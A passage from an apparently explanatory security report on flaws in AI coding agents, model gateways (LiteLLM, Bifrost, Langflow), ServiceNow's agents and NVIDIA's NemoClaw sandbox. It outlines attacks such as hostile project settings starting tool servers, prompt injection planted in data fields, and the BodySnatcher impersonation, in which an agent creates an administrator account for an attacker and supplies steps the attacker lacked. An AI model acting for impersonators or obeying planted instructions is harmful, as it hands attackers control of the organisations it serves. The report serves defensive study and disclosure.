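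| Flaw | What happened without consent | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099 | Plugins for Yarn, a package manager, ran from the project | 1.0.39 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | The project's tool servers started | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Requests carried the API key to an address the project chose | 2.0.65 |
| Nizry's findings | Git, hooks and a key-fetching script ran the project's commands | 2.0.71 |
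| CVE-2026-33068 | The project chose a permissive mode and the dialog didn't appear | 2.1.53 |
| CVE-2026-40068 | The project posed as a trusted folder and its hooks ran | 2.1.84 |

*How we contain Claude across products*, a post by Anthropic's engineers, lists "everything before the trust dialog" among the risks the company missed. It says the fixes for three such reports all delayed reading and acting on a project's configuration until the user accepts. The later flaws in the table suggest that this is hard to do throughout a large program.

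### The same mistake in OpenAI's Codex

Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal coding agent, had a flaw very similar to CVE-2025-59536. Mill and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-61260* that a file in the repository could make Codex load its configuration from a folder inside the project. Codex then started any MCP servers listed there without asking the user.

Check Point reported the flaw on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on August 20 in version 0.23.0, which no longer lets a project redirect Codex in this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and lists 0.23.0 itself as vulnerable. The listing is probably a mistake, because Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found that it worked.

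The problem predates coding agents. Nizry notes that VS Code and the JetBrains editors both had it with Git's status command in 2021. Anthropic could have learned from those cases, but the call looks harmless, and it's easy to see how its developers missed the danger.

### What does a yes cover?

All these vendors agree that a project shouldn't run commands before the user answers the trust prompt. Their disagreement with researchers about what the project may do afterwards is harder to resolve.

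In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described an attack on Claude Code that works after the user agrees to trust the project folder. The project lists a hostile tool server and approves it in the project's own settings, so the server starts as soon as the user presses Enter. The server runs outside any sandbox and can read files anywhere in the user's account, even if the model never calls a tool.

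Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, the company holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to its entire configuration, including the tool servers. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the server started before the user answered the trust prompt, but the boundary works as designed if the server starts after the user agrees.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users aren't giving informed consent. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning that a project's tool servers could execute code and an option to trust the folder with those servers disabled. In the version Adversa AI tested, users saw the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The dialog didn't mention the tool servers, which can reach beyond that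 folder.

The researchers also point to an inconsistency. If a project's settings would turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to "no". It showed no such warning when a project's settings approved the project's own servers, although a server can do damage without any decision by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defense.

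Adversa AI found that Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI also start a project's servers once the user trusts the folder. Gemini's trust dialog lists each server by name, Cursor's warns about servers in general, and Copilot's does not mention servers. An Adversa spokesman told SecurityWeek that this makes the problem a convention the tools share, not a Claude Code bug.

Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because developers run build scripts from projects they trust, and those scripts can do anything a tool server can. But in an August 2025 advisory, Anthropic treated an unclear warning as something to fix. The newer dialog is vaguer, and it's difficult to see why that should be acceptable.

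A list of servers wouldn't fully inform the user either. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed in August that a trusted project with no server or hook in its settings could make Claude Code run the project's own substitute for Git by changing where the program looks for commands. Codex reviews hooks a second time, and again whenever a hook's definition changes, but in Datadog's tests the project's tool servers started without a second review. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. A dialog that said this outright would probably help users more than an incomplete list.

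As of version 2.1.196, Claude Code no longer lets a cloned repository approve its own servers before the user trusts the folder, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Whether to trust the folder is still the main decision.

### What has to wait, and what waiting costs

Until the user answers the question of whether to trust a project, a coding agent should send no network request, release no secret and run no command that the project supplies. The Git flaws show that the agent also shouldn't run commands it chose itself if the project can change what they do. The project should not be able to influence whether the question appears. Anthropic's engineers add that developers should treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening on localhost like requests from the internet.

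The change is a small inconvenience for someone at a keyboard. Claude Code used to prepare the session before the user answered, so the user now presumably waits a little longer after pressing Enter. It normally remembers the answer for each folder. Teams lose some of the automatic setup that made shared settings attractive, particularly if they follow Adversa AI's advice and let only settings outside the repository approve servers. Each developer would then have to opt in once.

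Asking about every server separately would give users more prompts to answer and might not achieve much. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Those prompts concerned individual actions, not whole folders, but there is little reason to expect people to read repeated trust dialogs more carefully.

In *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, Immersive Labs objects that a developer who refuses to trust a project can't use the tool at all, and that trust granted to one's own project still applies months later, when the folder may contain a stranger's proposed changes. VS Code has a middle option called Restricted Mode. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes it as opening a folder with features such as the terminal, project settings and AI agents disabled or limited, though it can't stop a malicious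 extension from ignoring the mode.

The rule is hardest to apply when no user is present to approve the project. Many companies run coding agents automatically on each proposed change to a repository, and in these runs Claude Code loads the project's tool servers without asking. A stranger who proposes a change could therefore run a command on the company's build machine and steal any credentials stored there. Someone has to make the decision in advance, either by naming the permitted servers when starting the run or, as Adversa AI recommends, by running the agent only on changes a person has already reviewed. The second option removes much of the convenience, since many teams want the agent to do that first review.

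## LiteLLM's default keys and unchecked sessions

When Claude Code sent an API key to the wrong server, it put one team's account at risk. Many organizations keep their keys to several AI providers in a model gateway, a server between their applications and those providers. When an application sends a request, the gateway adds the right provider's key and forwards the request.

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that supports more than 100 providers. Organizations also use it to set budgets, filter prompts and connect agents to tools through MCP. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that LiteLLM was present in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the cloud security company Wiz.

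A break-in at the gateway can expose every agent behind it. The intruder can take the provider keys and read the prompts and replies that pass through. They can also change the replies, including by inserting tool calls that the model never made. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates this against agents such as Claude Code. A working sandbox around the agent should still confine an inserted command, but it can't protect the keys and conversations, because those are on the gateway.

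### One in ten public servers

LiteLLM's master key gives its holder administrator access. The gateway checks callers only if the operator has set one, according to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*. Two common ways of installing LiteLLM come with an example master key already filled in, and the quickstart guides use the same key, so anyone can look it up.

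In February 2026, Wiz's researchers scanned 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM servers. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key from the documentation. Of those, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 required the example key.

A positive result in a scan like this is good evidence that the server was misconfigured, since a properly configured one would have refused the key. The scan can't show what a server gave access to or whether anyone had already broken in. Some of the 294 may have been demonstrations with no valuable keys, and a few may have been honeypots, decoy servers that researchers run to record attacks. Wiz runs LiteLLM honeypots that accept the example key.

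The 9.6% covers only public LiteLLM gateways, because a scan from outside can't reach those on private networks. The rate on private networks could easily be higher, since people who think the network protects them have less reason to change the default key. Expert Insights wrote in September that nearly one in ten public servers "still" accepts the default key, but the measurement was seven months old by then.

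### A failed check that let the caller in (CVE-2026-59822)

The same researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for places where a caller's input could run as a program. One finding was in the code that authenticates agents connecting to tools through MCP.

That code had to handle two kinds of bearer token, LiteLLM keys and OAuth tokens from services such as GitHub. LiteLLM was supposed to pass each OAuth token on to that service's tool server, which fits awkwardly with MCP's rule against passing a client's token to another service. LiteLLM first tried the token as one of its own keys. If that failed, it treated the token as meant for another service and let the request continue with an empty identity, so any text would work as a token, even a single letter.

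The patch narrows the assumption, as Corgea explains:

```
Before: if the key check fails, assume the token is for another service and continue
After:  continue only if every tool server in the request is set up for OAuth
```

The old rule was tolerable when another service checked the token afterwards, but nothing checked it for tool servers that didn't use OAuth. The patched code also refuses the request if it can't determine which tool server the caller wants.

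MITRE's official record, *LiteLLM* (2026), rates the flaw at 8.8 and confirms that an attacker needed no account and no help from a user. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0, released in April. Shriki reports that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of servers on the internet.

An attacker with the empty identity could reach the tool servers that the operator had opened to all keys. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for "internal knowledge bases, calendar integrations" and other low-risk uses, but an internal knowledge base is low-risk only when its readers are employees. If the operator had opened a database or file tool this way, the attacker could query the database or write files.

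Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes what looks like the same mistake, but lists version 1.81.16 as the fix. Either the first repair was incomplete or the two records list different fixed versions for the same flaw. Operators should upgrade to at least the later of the two versions.

### From administrator to the cloud account

CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run code on the gateway. LiteLLM allows administrators to write their own guardrails, which are checks on prompts and replies, as short Python programs. It searched a guardrail for dangerous patterns and ran it in a sandbox when an administrator tested it, but skipped both protections when the administrator registered it for real use. The code then ran immediately with root privileges inside the container. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.82.0, in February.

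A stranger can't combine the two flaws to run code, because a meaningless token reaches only MCP tools and registering a guardrail takes an administrator. The example master key, however, makes anyone who uses it an administrator. On a server that used that key and ran a LiteLLM version older than 1.82.0, a stranger could get root in the container with one request. Servers with no authentication had the same problem, because LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. The developers changed that when they fixed the guardrails.

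Root in a container is not root on the host, so the container still gives the host some protection. But the gateway's secrets are inside the container, where the attacker can reach them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that intruders on the company's honeypots took the master key from the running gateway's memory.

Administrators can also reach the organization's cloud account. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address that outsiders can't reach, where a machine can fetch temporary credentials. LiteLLM lets administrators create routes that forward requests to any address, including this one, so someone with administrator access can use the gateway to fetch the machine's credentials and return them. Amazon's newer version of the service requires an extra header to prevent this, but LiteLLM forwards headers too. Because the gateway itself sends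 the request, as configured, running it in a container doesn't block the request unless the container's network access is also restricted.

This route has no CVE number and no fix, because the feature works as intended if administrators are trustworthy. The same is true of the feature that lets an administrator register a local tool server, which the gateway then starts as a program. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a design trade-off and reports that Obsidian Security used it to get a command line on version 1.88.0, well after the guardrail fix. Anyone who becomes an administrator can still run code, so security depends almost entirely on the login.

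### Ordinary accounts with too much power

Several other LiteLLM flaws required a login, but a much weaker one than an administrator's. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Check Point published details of two of them on October 13.

CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check on the route that changes the gateway's configuration. Anyone with a valid key could use the route, even if the key belonged to a read-only account. Zenity Labs reproduced the attack on version 1.74.0, where a read-only user could read the server's secret files, send provider keys to an outside address, or replace the administrator's password and log in with the new one.

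CVE-2026-59823 let an account holder redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which exposed the provider keys that the gateway attaches to them. Much the same flaw had already appeared in OpenClaw's dashboard and Claude Code.

Part of the October warning was already public. LiteLLM's founders had disclosed CVE-2026-35029 in April in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), which stressed that outsiders without a key could not exploit it. Sources disagree about which version fixed it. *Security Update* names 1.83.0 and Check Point names 1.83.9, perhaps because 1.83.9 was the first version to fix both flaws. Zenity Labs found that 1.81.0 already refused the attack. None of these versions fixes everything, because the token flaw lasted until 1.84.0.

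The April update also covers a flaw in how LiteLLM handled passwords. The gateway stored them as hashes, scrambled forms meant to be useless if stolen, but several routes revealed the hashes to any logged-in user, and the login page accepted a hash in place of the password.

| LiteLLM weakness | What the attacker needed first | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| No master key set | Nothing | Administrator access, until LiteLLM changed this |
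| Example master key | The key from the documentation | Administrator access |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Nothing | Tools open to all keys |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any valid key | Control of the configuration |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Provider keys |
| Password hashes | Any valid key | Other users' accounts |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access | Code running as root in the container |
| Forwarding routes | Administrator access | Cloud credentials |

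The flaws that required "any valid key" matter most in companies that give keys to many employees and contractors. A low-privilege key is also easier to leak, because people paste it into scripts.

### Bifrost left its management interface open

Bifrost, another open-source gateway, came with authentication switched off on its management interface, which is its control plane. *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-90898, which JFrog researcher Yuval Moravchick discovered and which has a severity score of 9.8. A stranger could ask Bifrost to register a local tool server, and Bifrost would immediately run the command meant to start it.

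Whether a stranger could reach Bifrost's management interface depended on how the operator had installed it. The ordinary program listened only on the loopback address. The official container image listened on every address, because a program inside a container must do that to be reachable, so an operator who published the port also exposed the management interface. Running Bifrost in a container therefore made it easier to attack. The commands ran as an ordinary user, not root, but that user could still read the provider keys.

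Bifrost's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.1.0, which refuses to register a local tool server for an unauthenticated caller. This blocks the worst consequence but doesn't require a login for the whole interface. The developers had already patched a similar flaw. JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how, before version 2.0.0, an unauthenticated caller could make some builds download and run a plugin. Both flaws depended on authentication being off by default, and turning it on would probably have prevented both.

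### Whose fault is a default?

LiteLLM considers a missing master key the operator's mistake. In a copy of its security policy, it lists attacks that need "a misconfiguration on setup" among its known non-issues, with the missing master key as its example. It says such attacks "are not considered vulnerable".

This argument has some merit. A stranger can use the default key only after an operator puts the gateway on the public internet, and about nine in ten operators in Wiz's sample had changed the key. A setup that works on the first attempt also helps newcomers trying LiteLLM on a laptop.

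But "misconfiguration" is an odd word for leaving software unchanged, and the example key is in LiteLLM's own installation files. Bifrost's open interface was also an insecure state that the operator could have changed, and it got a CVE number, a score of 9.8 and a patch. It's hard to see why that is a critical vulnerability while LiteLLM's example key is out of scope.

CVE-2026-35030, which Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed in April, affected only gateways whose operators had turned on a particular kind of signed login token. To save time, LiteLLM stored each token's owner under the token's first 20 characters, but tokens of the same type usually start with the same characters. An attacker could forge a token with the right beginning and take over another user's session. LiteLLM now uses a code calculated from the whole token. The developers were clearly responsible for the bug, and an operator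 who turned on a documented feature had no way to know about it. But the feature was off by default, so the flaw affected far fewer people than its critical rating might suggest.

The operator is responsible for exposing a gateway to the internet, but the developer is responsible for what the default settings then allow. The defaults are easy to fix. LiteLLM could generate a random master key during installation, much as OpenClaw now generates its gateway token, or refuse to listen on a public address until the operator has set a key. Wiz recommends requiring authentication by default, and lists Langflow, Flowise and Ollama among the AI tools that ship without it.

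### Evidence of real attacks

CISA adds a flaw to its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog when it has evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Its 2026 additions include three flaws in LiteLLM and four in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen.

| Flaw | Software | In the catalog | Login needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow | March 25, 2026 | None |
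| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM | By May 11, 2026 | Apparently none |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow | May 21, 2026 | None, but a user had to visit a hostile page |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | June 2026 | Any account |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Langflow | By July 10, 2026 | Any account |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Langflow | August 4, 2026 | None |
| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM | September 2, 2026 | None |

CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in the step that checks a caller's key. LiteLLM put the text of the key into a database command, so a caller could send a "key" that changed the command. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attackers could read the database and possibly alter it. According to The Hacker News, attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7, as Dholakia and Jaffer announced in *Security Update*.

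CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in LiteLLM's feature for testing a tool server before saving it. According to The Hacker News, any account holder could submit a configuration containing a command, and LiteLLM would run it. On Wiz's honeypots, attackers used this to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and their fake tool server returned a proper MCP reply so that the test would appear to succeed. Attackers could also skip the login by combining this flaw with one in Starlette, a web framework. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks of this kind.

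The evidence that CVE-2026-59822 was exploited is less clear. Wiz first saw it exploited on July 7, a day before the CVE record appeared and about ten weeks after the patch. But the example Wiz published is a request for the gateway's list of models, which isn't part of MCP. On its own, that looks more like someone testing whether the server accepts a nonsense token. A July 9 note from CISA in the official record still listed no exploitation. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on September 2, which is stronger evidence.

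Langflow's flaws include most ways of bypassing a login. In CVE-2026-33017, a route for building public workflows let unauthenticated users run code, according to the catalog entry in thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*. CVE-2026-9198 combined an authentication bypass with a code execution flaw, according to Field Effect, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 as affected. CVE-2026-55255 let one user run another's workflow by supplying its ID, according to Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026).

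CVE-2025-34291 is the closest to the OpenClaw attacks. Adlam explains in *Langflow CVE-2025-34291* that Langflow's rules on requests from other sites were too permissive, so a hostile page could use a visitor's existing login to take over the account and run code. Langflow's developers released a fix in December 2025. More than five months later, on May 29, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) was still warning of active attacks.

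Attackers may have exploited a flaw even if it isn't in the catalog. The Stack reported that another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-5027, was still missing from the catalog a week after the first reports that attackers were exploiting it. Neither Bifrost flaw was in the catalog on September 22. A listing also doesn't show how many victims there were.

Zenity Labs says attackers are abusing CVE-2026-35029, a LiteLLM flaw not listed above. Its honeypots recorded about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative routes from 73 addresses between February and June. The first attempts to change the configuration came on April 7, the day after the CVE was published, and some requests in May copied the technique for reading secret files. But nearly all the traffic carried either no key or a default one, and Zenity Labs saw no low-privilege keys in use. Someone with a working master key is already an administrator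 and doesn't need the flaw. The attackers had apparently borrowed the technique but were relying on operators not having changed the default key, a problem that patching the permission check wouldn't fix.

On October 21, attackers used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0, that stole credentials. LiteLLM (2026) withdrew it and reported that earlier versions did not contain the malware. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the victim installs the attacker's code as part of a trusted product, so it did not involve the gateway's login. But it came eight days after Check Point published its findings, and an operator who responded to them by installing the newest version that morning could have lost the keys they were trying to protect.

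## ServiceNow's agents and impersonation by email address

LiteLLM operators could change the default master key, but customers of a hosted business platform often have less control. In 2025, ServiceNow shipped chatbot connections that used the same secret for every customer. A second flaw let anyone with that secret act as any user whose email address they knew.

Companies use ServiceNow to handle support tickets, hardware orders and requests to HR. Each customer has a separate copy, called an instance, which usually runs on ServiceNow's servers. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, and named it BodySnatcher. An attacker didn't need a hostile web page or any access to the victim's machine.

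### How a chat message gets a user's identity

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, originally followed fixed scripts, called topics, for tasks such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. The Virtual Agent API lets employees use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow.

The platform therefore has to establish which outside service is sending a message and which employee wrote it. The service can identify itself by presenting a fixed secret, and a feature called auto-linking matches the employee to a ServiceNow account. The rest of the conversation runs with that account's rights.

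This is a reasonable design if only the real chat service has the secret, because that service has already identified the person typing. But ServiceNow later added connections for outside AI agents, and AppOmni found two faults in them:

- **The secret:** ServiceNow used the same one in every customer's instance and never changed it, so anyone who learned it could use it against all of them.
- **The link:** A sender with the secret only had to supply an existing user's email address, and the platform treated them as that user.

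The secret alone gave an attacker little, because the platform still treated the sender as an unauthenticated outsider. Email linking then made the platform treat the sender as the employee whose address they gave. An email address identifies an account but doesn't prove that the sender owns it. OpenClaw's chat adapters made a similar mistake by trusting names that could be changed. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its own memory files for someone who had copied its owner's display name.

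### Why the login protections didn't help

With single sign-on, employees log in to many services through one company login page. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Many companies rely on both, which normally take effect when someone logs in.

The attacker never logged in. The platform attached an account to the conversation because the message contained that account's email address. As AppOmni writes, the attack bypassed both protections, because the code that attached the account never used either one. Strict login rules therefore did not make a company any less exposed.

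Requiring a second factor at the linking step would have stopped the attack. ServiceNow supported this, but the new connections didn't use it. AppOmni warns administrators that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that performs the link must also check the second factor.

Costello does not think mandatory single sign-on would have stopped him from logging in to an account he had created through the attack. An attacker with an administrator's rights could have told an agent to allow direct logins or to build an interface that needed no login.

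### The harm without agents

On their own, the two faults let a stranger send messages in someone else's name. In AppOmni's example, an attacker posing as an administrator messages a company's human support staff and asks them to create an account for a contractor. The replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so the attacker couldn't answer a follow-up question.

AppOmni calls this risk "relatively minimal". That may slightly understate it, because a busy support worker might well do what an administrator asks. The chatbot's fixed topics also ran under the victim's identity. They could do only what their developers had written, but a company that had built one for something sensitive was presumably at greater risk.

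### What the agents added

Outside agents could give work to ServiceNow's own agents through a separate interface that required a login. But the code behind that interface converted each request into a chatbot message and put it in the chatbot's queue. Costello worked out the message format and sent an equivalent request through the chatbot interface, where the shared secret was enough.

Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the user had the necessary permissions. The company did not have to deploy it to a suitable channel first, although people had generally believed it did. An attacker could therefore reach agents that a company had never used.

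One of these was an example agent that came with ServiceNow's agent software and could create records in any table of the database. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so the agent could create an administrator. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

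The agent also supplied an ID that he couldn't see. He needed the new account's ID to assign the role, but the replies went elsewhere. He asked the agent to create the account and assign the role in one request, and it used the ID from the first step to complete the second. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), which tested three commercial agents, reports that agents offer limited protection to flawed services behind them and may help an attacker by supplying missing steps.

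ServiceNow had set the tool to ask for confirmation before each change. But the agent asked in the same conversation the attacker was using, so the attacker could approve the change. Costello couldn't see the request, but he could predict roughly when it would come and send his approval then.

The agent had no rights beyond the administrator's. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an attacker could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". Before the agents, an attacker could not have performed most of those operations from a chat window. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker could do more in a company that had built more agents for powerful or sensitive actions.

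### Dates, versions and severity

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow reserved a CVE number on October 28 and fixed the flaw on October 30, but at first only customers could read its advisory. The public record appeared on January 12, 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that it waited to give customers who run their own copies time to update.

AppOmni lists these versions:

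| Application | Affected | First fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The sources agree on which versions fixed the problem but not on which version introduced it. ServiceNow's entry in the MITRE record lists affected versions starting at 5.0.26, while CVELogic's *CVE-2025-12420* lists every version of the agent software before 5.1.18. AppOmni's starting point of 5.0.24 seems the most reliable, because AppOmni identifies it as the version that introduced the faulty connections.

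AppOmni also writes that customers on ServiceNow's own servers didn't need to do anything, which was true of most of them. The October update reached "the majority of hosted instances", according to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. The MITRE record adds that ServiceNow provided updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations", so some of them may have had to install one.

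ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the NVD entry, lists that score but adds no CVSS version 4 score of its own. The high rating seems right, since the attack needed no account and could give the attacker full administrator access.

More oddly, ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent but not the shared secret or the email link. Those are authentication failures, and without them a stranger could not have reached the agent.

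AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time. The claim is hard to assess, particularly since the flaw has no known victims, and AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. Costello told TechInformed that "all customers were at risk" because every customer received the example agent. According to AppOmni, the example agent came with ServiceNow's agent software, so "all customers" probably means all those who had installed that software.

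### Was it exploited?

ServiceNow told customers that it was not aware of any attacks on their instances, according to Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026). CISA's January 14 note in the MITRE record also lists no exploitation.

This is somewhat reassuring, but an attack would have been easy to miss. Costello says investigators can't tell from the conversation logs whether someone has impersonated the user who started a conversation. They would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address, or a new account with an outside email address.

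*ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a different incident, disclosed in June, in which someone apparently exploited a bug in another ServiceNow interface to access customer data.

### What the fix changed

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the connections' secrets and remove the example agent. This stopped the attack as Costello had demonstrated it, but neither measure changed the rule that a sender with the right secret needs only an email address to impersonate a user. Keeping out someone who stole a new secret would still require a second factor at the linking step.

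Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. AppOmni recommends reviewing each agent before deployment and switching off those that nobody uses. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents idle for more than 90 days. Switching off unused agents would leave an impersonator with fewer to use, though it wouldn't prevent impersonation.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide rights that uses them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

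Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user probably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains the problem by saying that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to specify which it was using for each task. His solution was to have users pass the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it.

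*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the problem also exists outside AI, but that language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority. ServiceNow saw this in an internal test when its staff persuaded an HR agent to change salaries (Cross, 2026, *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*).

AppOmni had found another example on the same platform. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* explains that a user with few rights could plant instructions in a data field and wait for a more privileged user's agent to read them. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow said the behavior was intentional and clarified its documentation.

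Whether BodySnatcher counts as a confused deputy attack depends on the definition. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a confused deputy requires an authenticated user who lacks a right and an agent that has it. BodySnatcher doesn't fit, because the platform had identified the user as an administrator, who was allowed to create accounts. The broader definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires only that someone without a right sends a request and a program with the right carries it out. BodySnatcher fits this definition, because the attacker had no rights on the platform.

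The distinction matters because the usual remedy is to make the agent act with the user's rights instead of its own. ServiceNow's agent already depended on the user's permissions, but this didn't help because the platform had misidentified the user. If any part of the system was a confused deputy, it was the linking step, which could attach any account to a conversation and attached a user's account to a stranger's.

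*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes the stricter requirement that every step of an agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human. The administrator in Costello's demonstration had granted nothing, so a platform that enforced this rule should have refused the request at the linking step.

### Would a sandbox have helped?

Even a perfect sandbox could have stopped the attack only by also stopping ServiceNow's example agent from doing its job. The agent's job was to create records, so the sandbox would have had to let it reach the database. The attack used that same access to make two ordinary changes, without running any code from the attacker or touching the host's files.

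*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places where a system can check an agent's actions. It concludes that a sandbox controls effects on the host but can't determine whether a user's task authorizes an email or a file transfer. A check in the service itself is closer to the data, but often can identify only whose credentials the request carries. In this case, the request would have looked like an administrator creating an account.

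ServiceNow has also had sandbox escapes. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026) describes CVE-2026-6875, which let an unauthenticated attacker break out of the platform's sandbox and run code. A stronger sandbox could have stopped this attack. Paganini (2026), in *Attackers Exploit Critical ServiceNow RCE Flaw CVE-2026-6875*, reports that attackers began using the flaw against self-hosted instances on July 17, 2026, three days after its disclosure.

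Narrower permissions would have done more against BodySnatcher. An agent that could write to the ticket table but not the user and role tables could not have created an administrator, no matter who was instructing it. The attacker could still have filed false tickets.

Surapani and colleagues also recommend asking the owner again before high-risk actions such as permission changes. ServiceNow's agent asked twice, but in a conversation the attacker controlled. Sending the same question to the real administrator's phone would probably have stopped the attack.

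## NemoClaw and the limits of a sandbox placed around a platform

OpenClaw's own sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, but the gateway stays outside it on the host. In March 2026 NVIDIA released NemoClaw, an open-source package that puts all of OpenClaw in a sandbox. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* describes NemoClaw as a safer way to run such agents, though NVIDIA's *Release Notes* still call it an early preview.

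In August, researchers showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the model behind a NemoClaw agent without breaking any of the sandbox's limits.

### What NemoClaw confines

NemoClaw relies on another NVIDIA program, OpenShell, to create the sandbox and enforce its rules. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* divides the controls into five layers:

| Layer | What it controls | Can the operator change it while the sandbox runs? |
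|---|---|---|
| Network | Where the agent can connect | Yes |
| Files | What the agent can read and write | No, the basic layout requires a new sandbox |
| Processes | What programs can do, such as gaining extra privileges | No, this requires a new sandbox |
| Gateway authentication | Which devices and clients can connect | No, NemoClaw sets this during installation |
| Inference | Which models the agent can use, and who holds the keys | Yes |

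The Linux kernel enforces many of these limits. Landlock, a kernel feature, restricts file access, and NemoClaw adds a system-call filter. The sandbox also has an isolated network, and all outgoing traffic passes through an OpenShell proxy.

By default, the agent can connect only to addresses on an approved list. A rule can also limit which programs may use an address, so that, for example, only Git can reach GitHub. OpenShell identifies the program from the kernel's records and takes a fingerprint of its file, so a different program that replaces Git under the same name can't use Git's access. If the agent tries an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator whether to allow it. An approval lasts until the operator destroys and rebuilds the sandbox.

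OpenShell's gateway, which is separate from OpenClaw's, enforces the network rules from outside the sandbox. It also keeps the keys to model providers away from the agent. With NVIDIA's hosted models, for instance, the agent sends a placeholder, and OpenShell replaces it with the real key as the request leaves.

### Earlier attacks it would have limited

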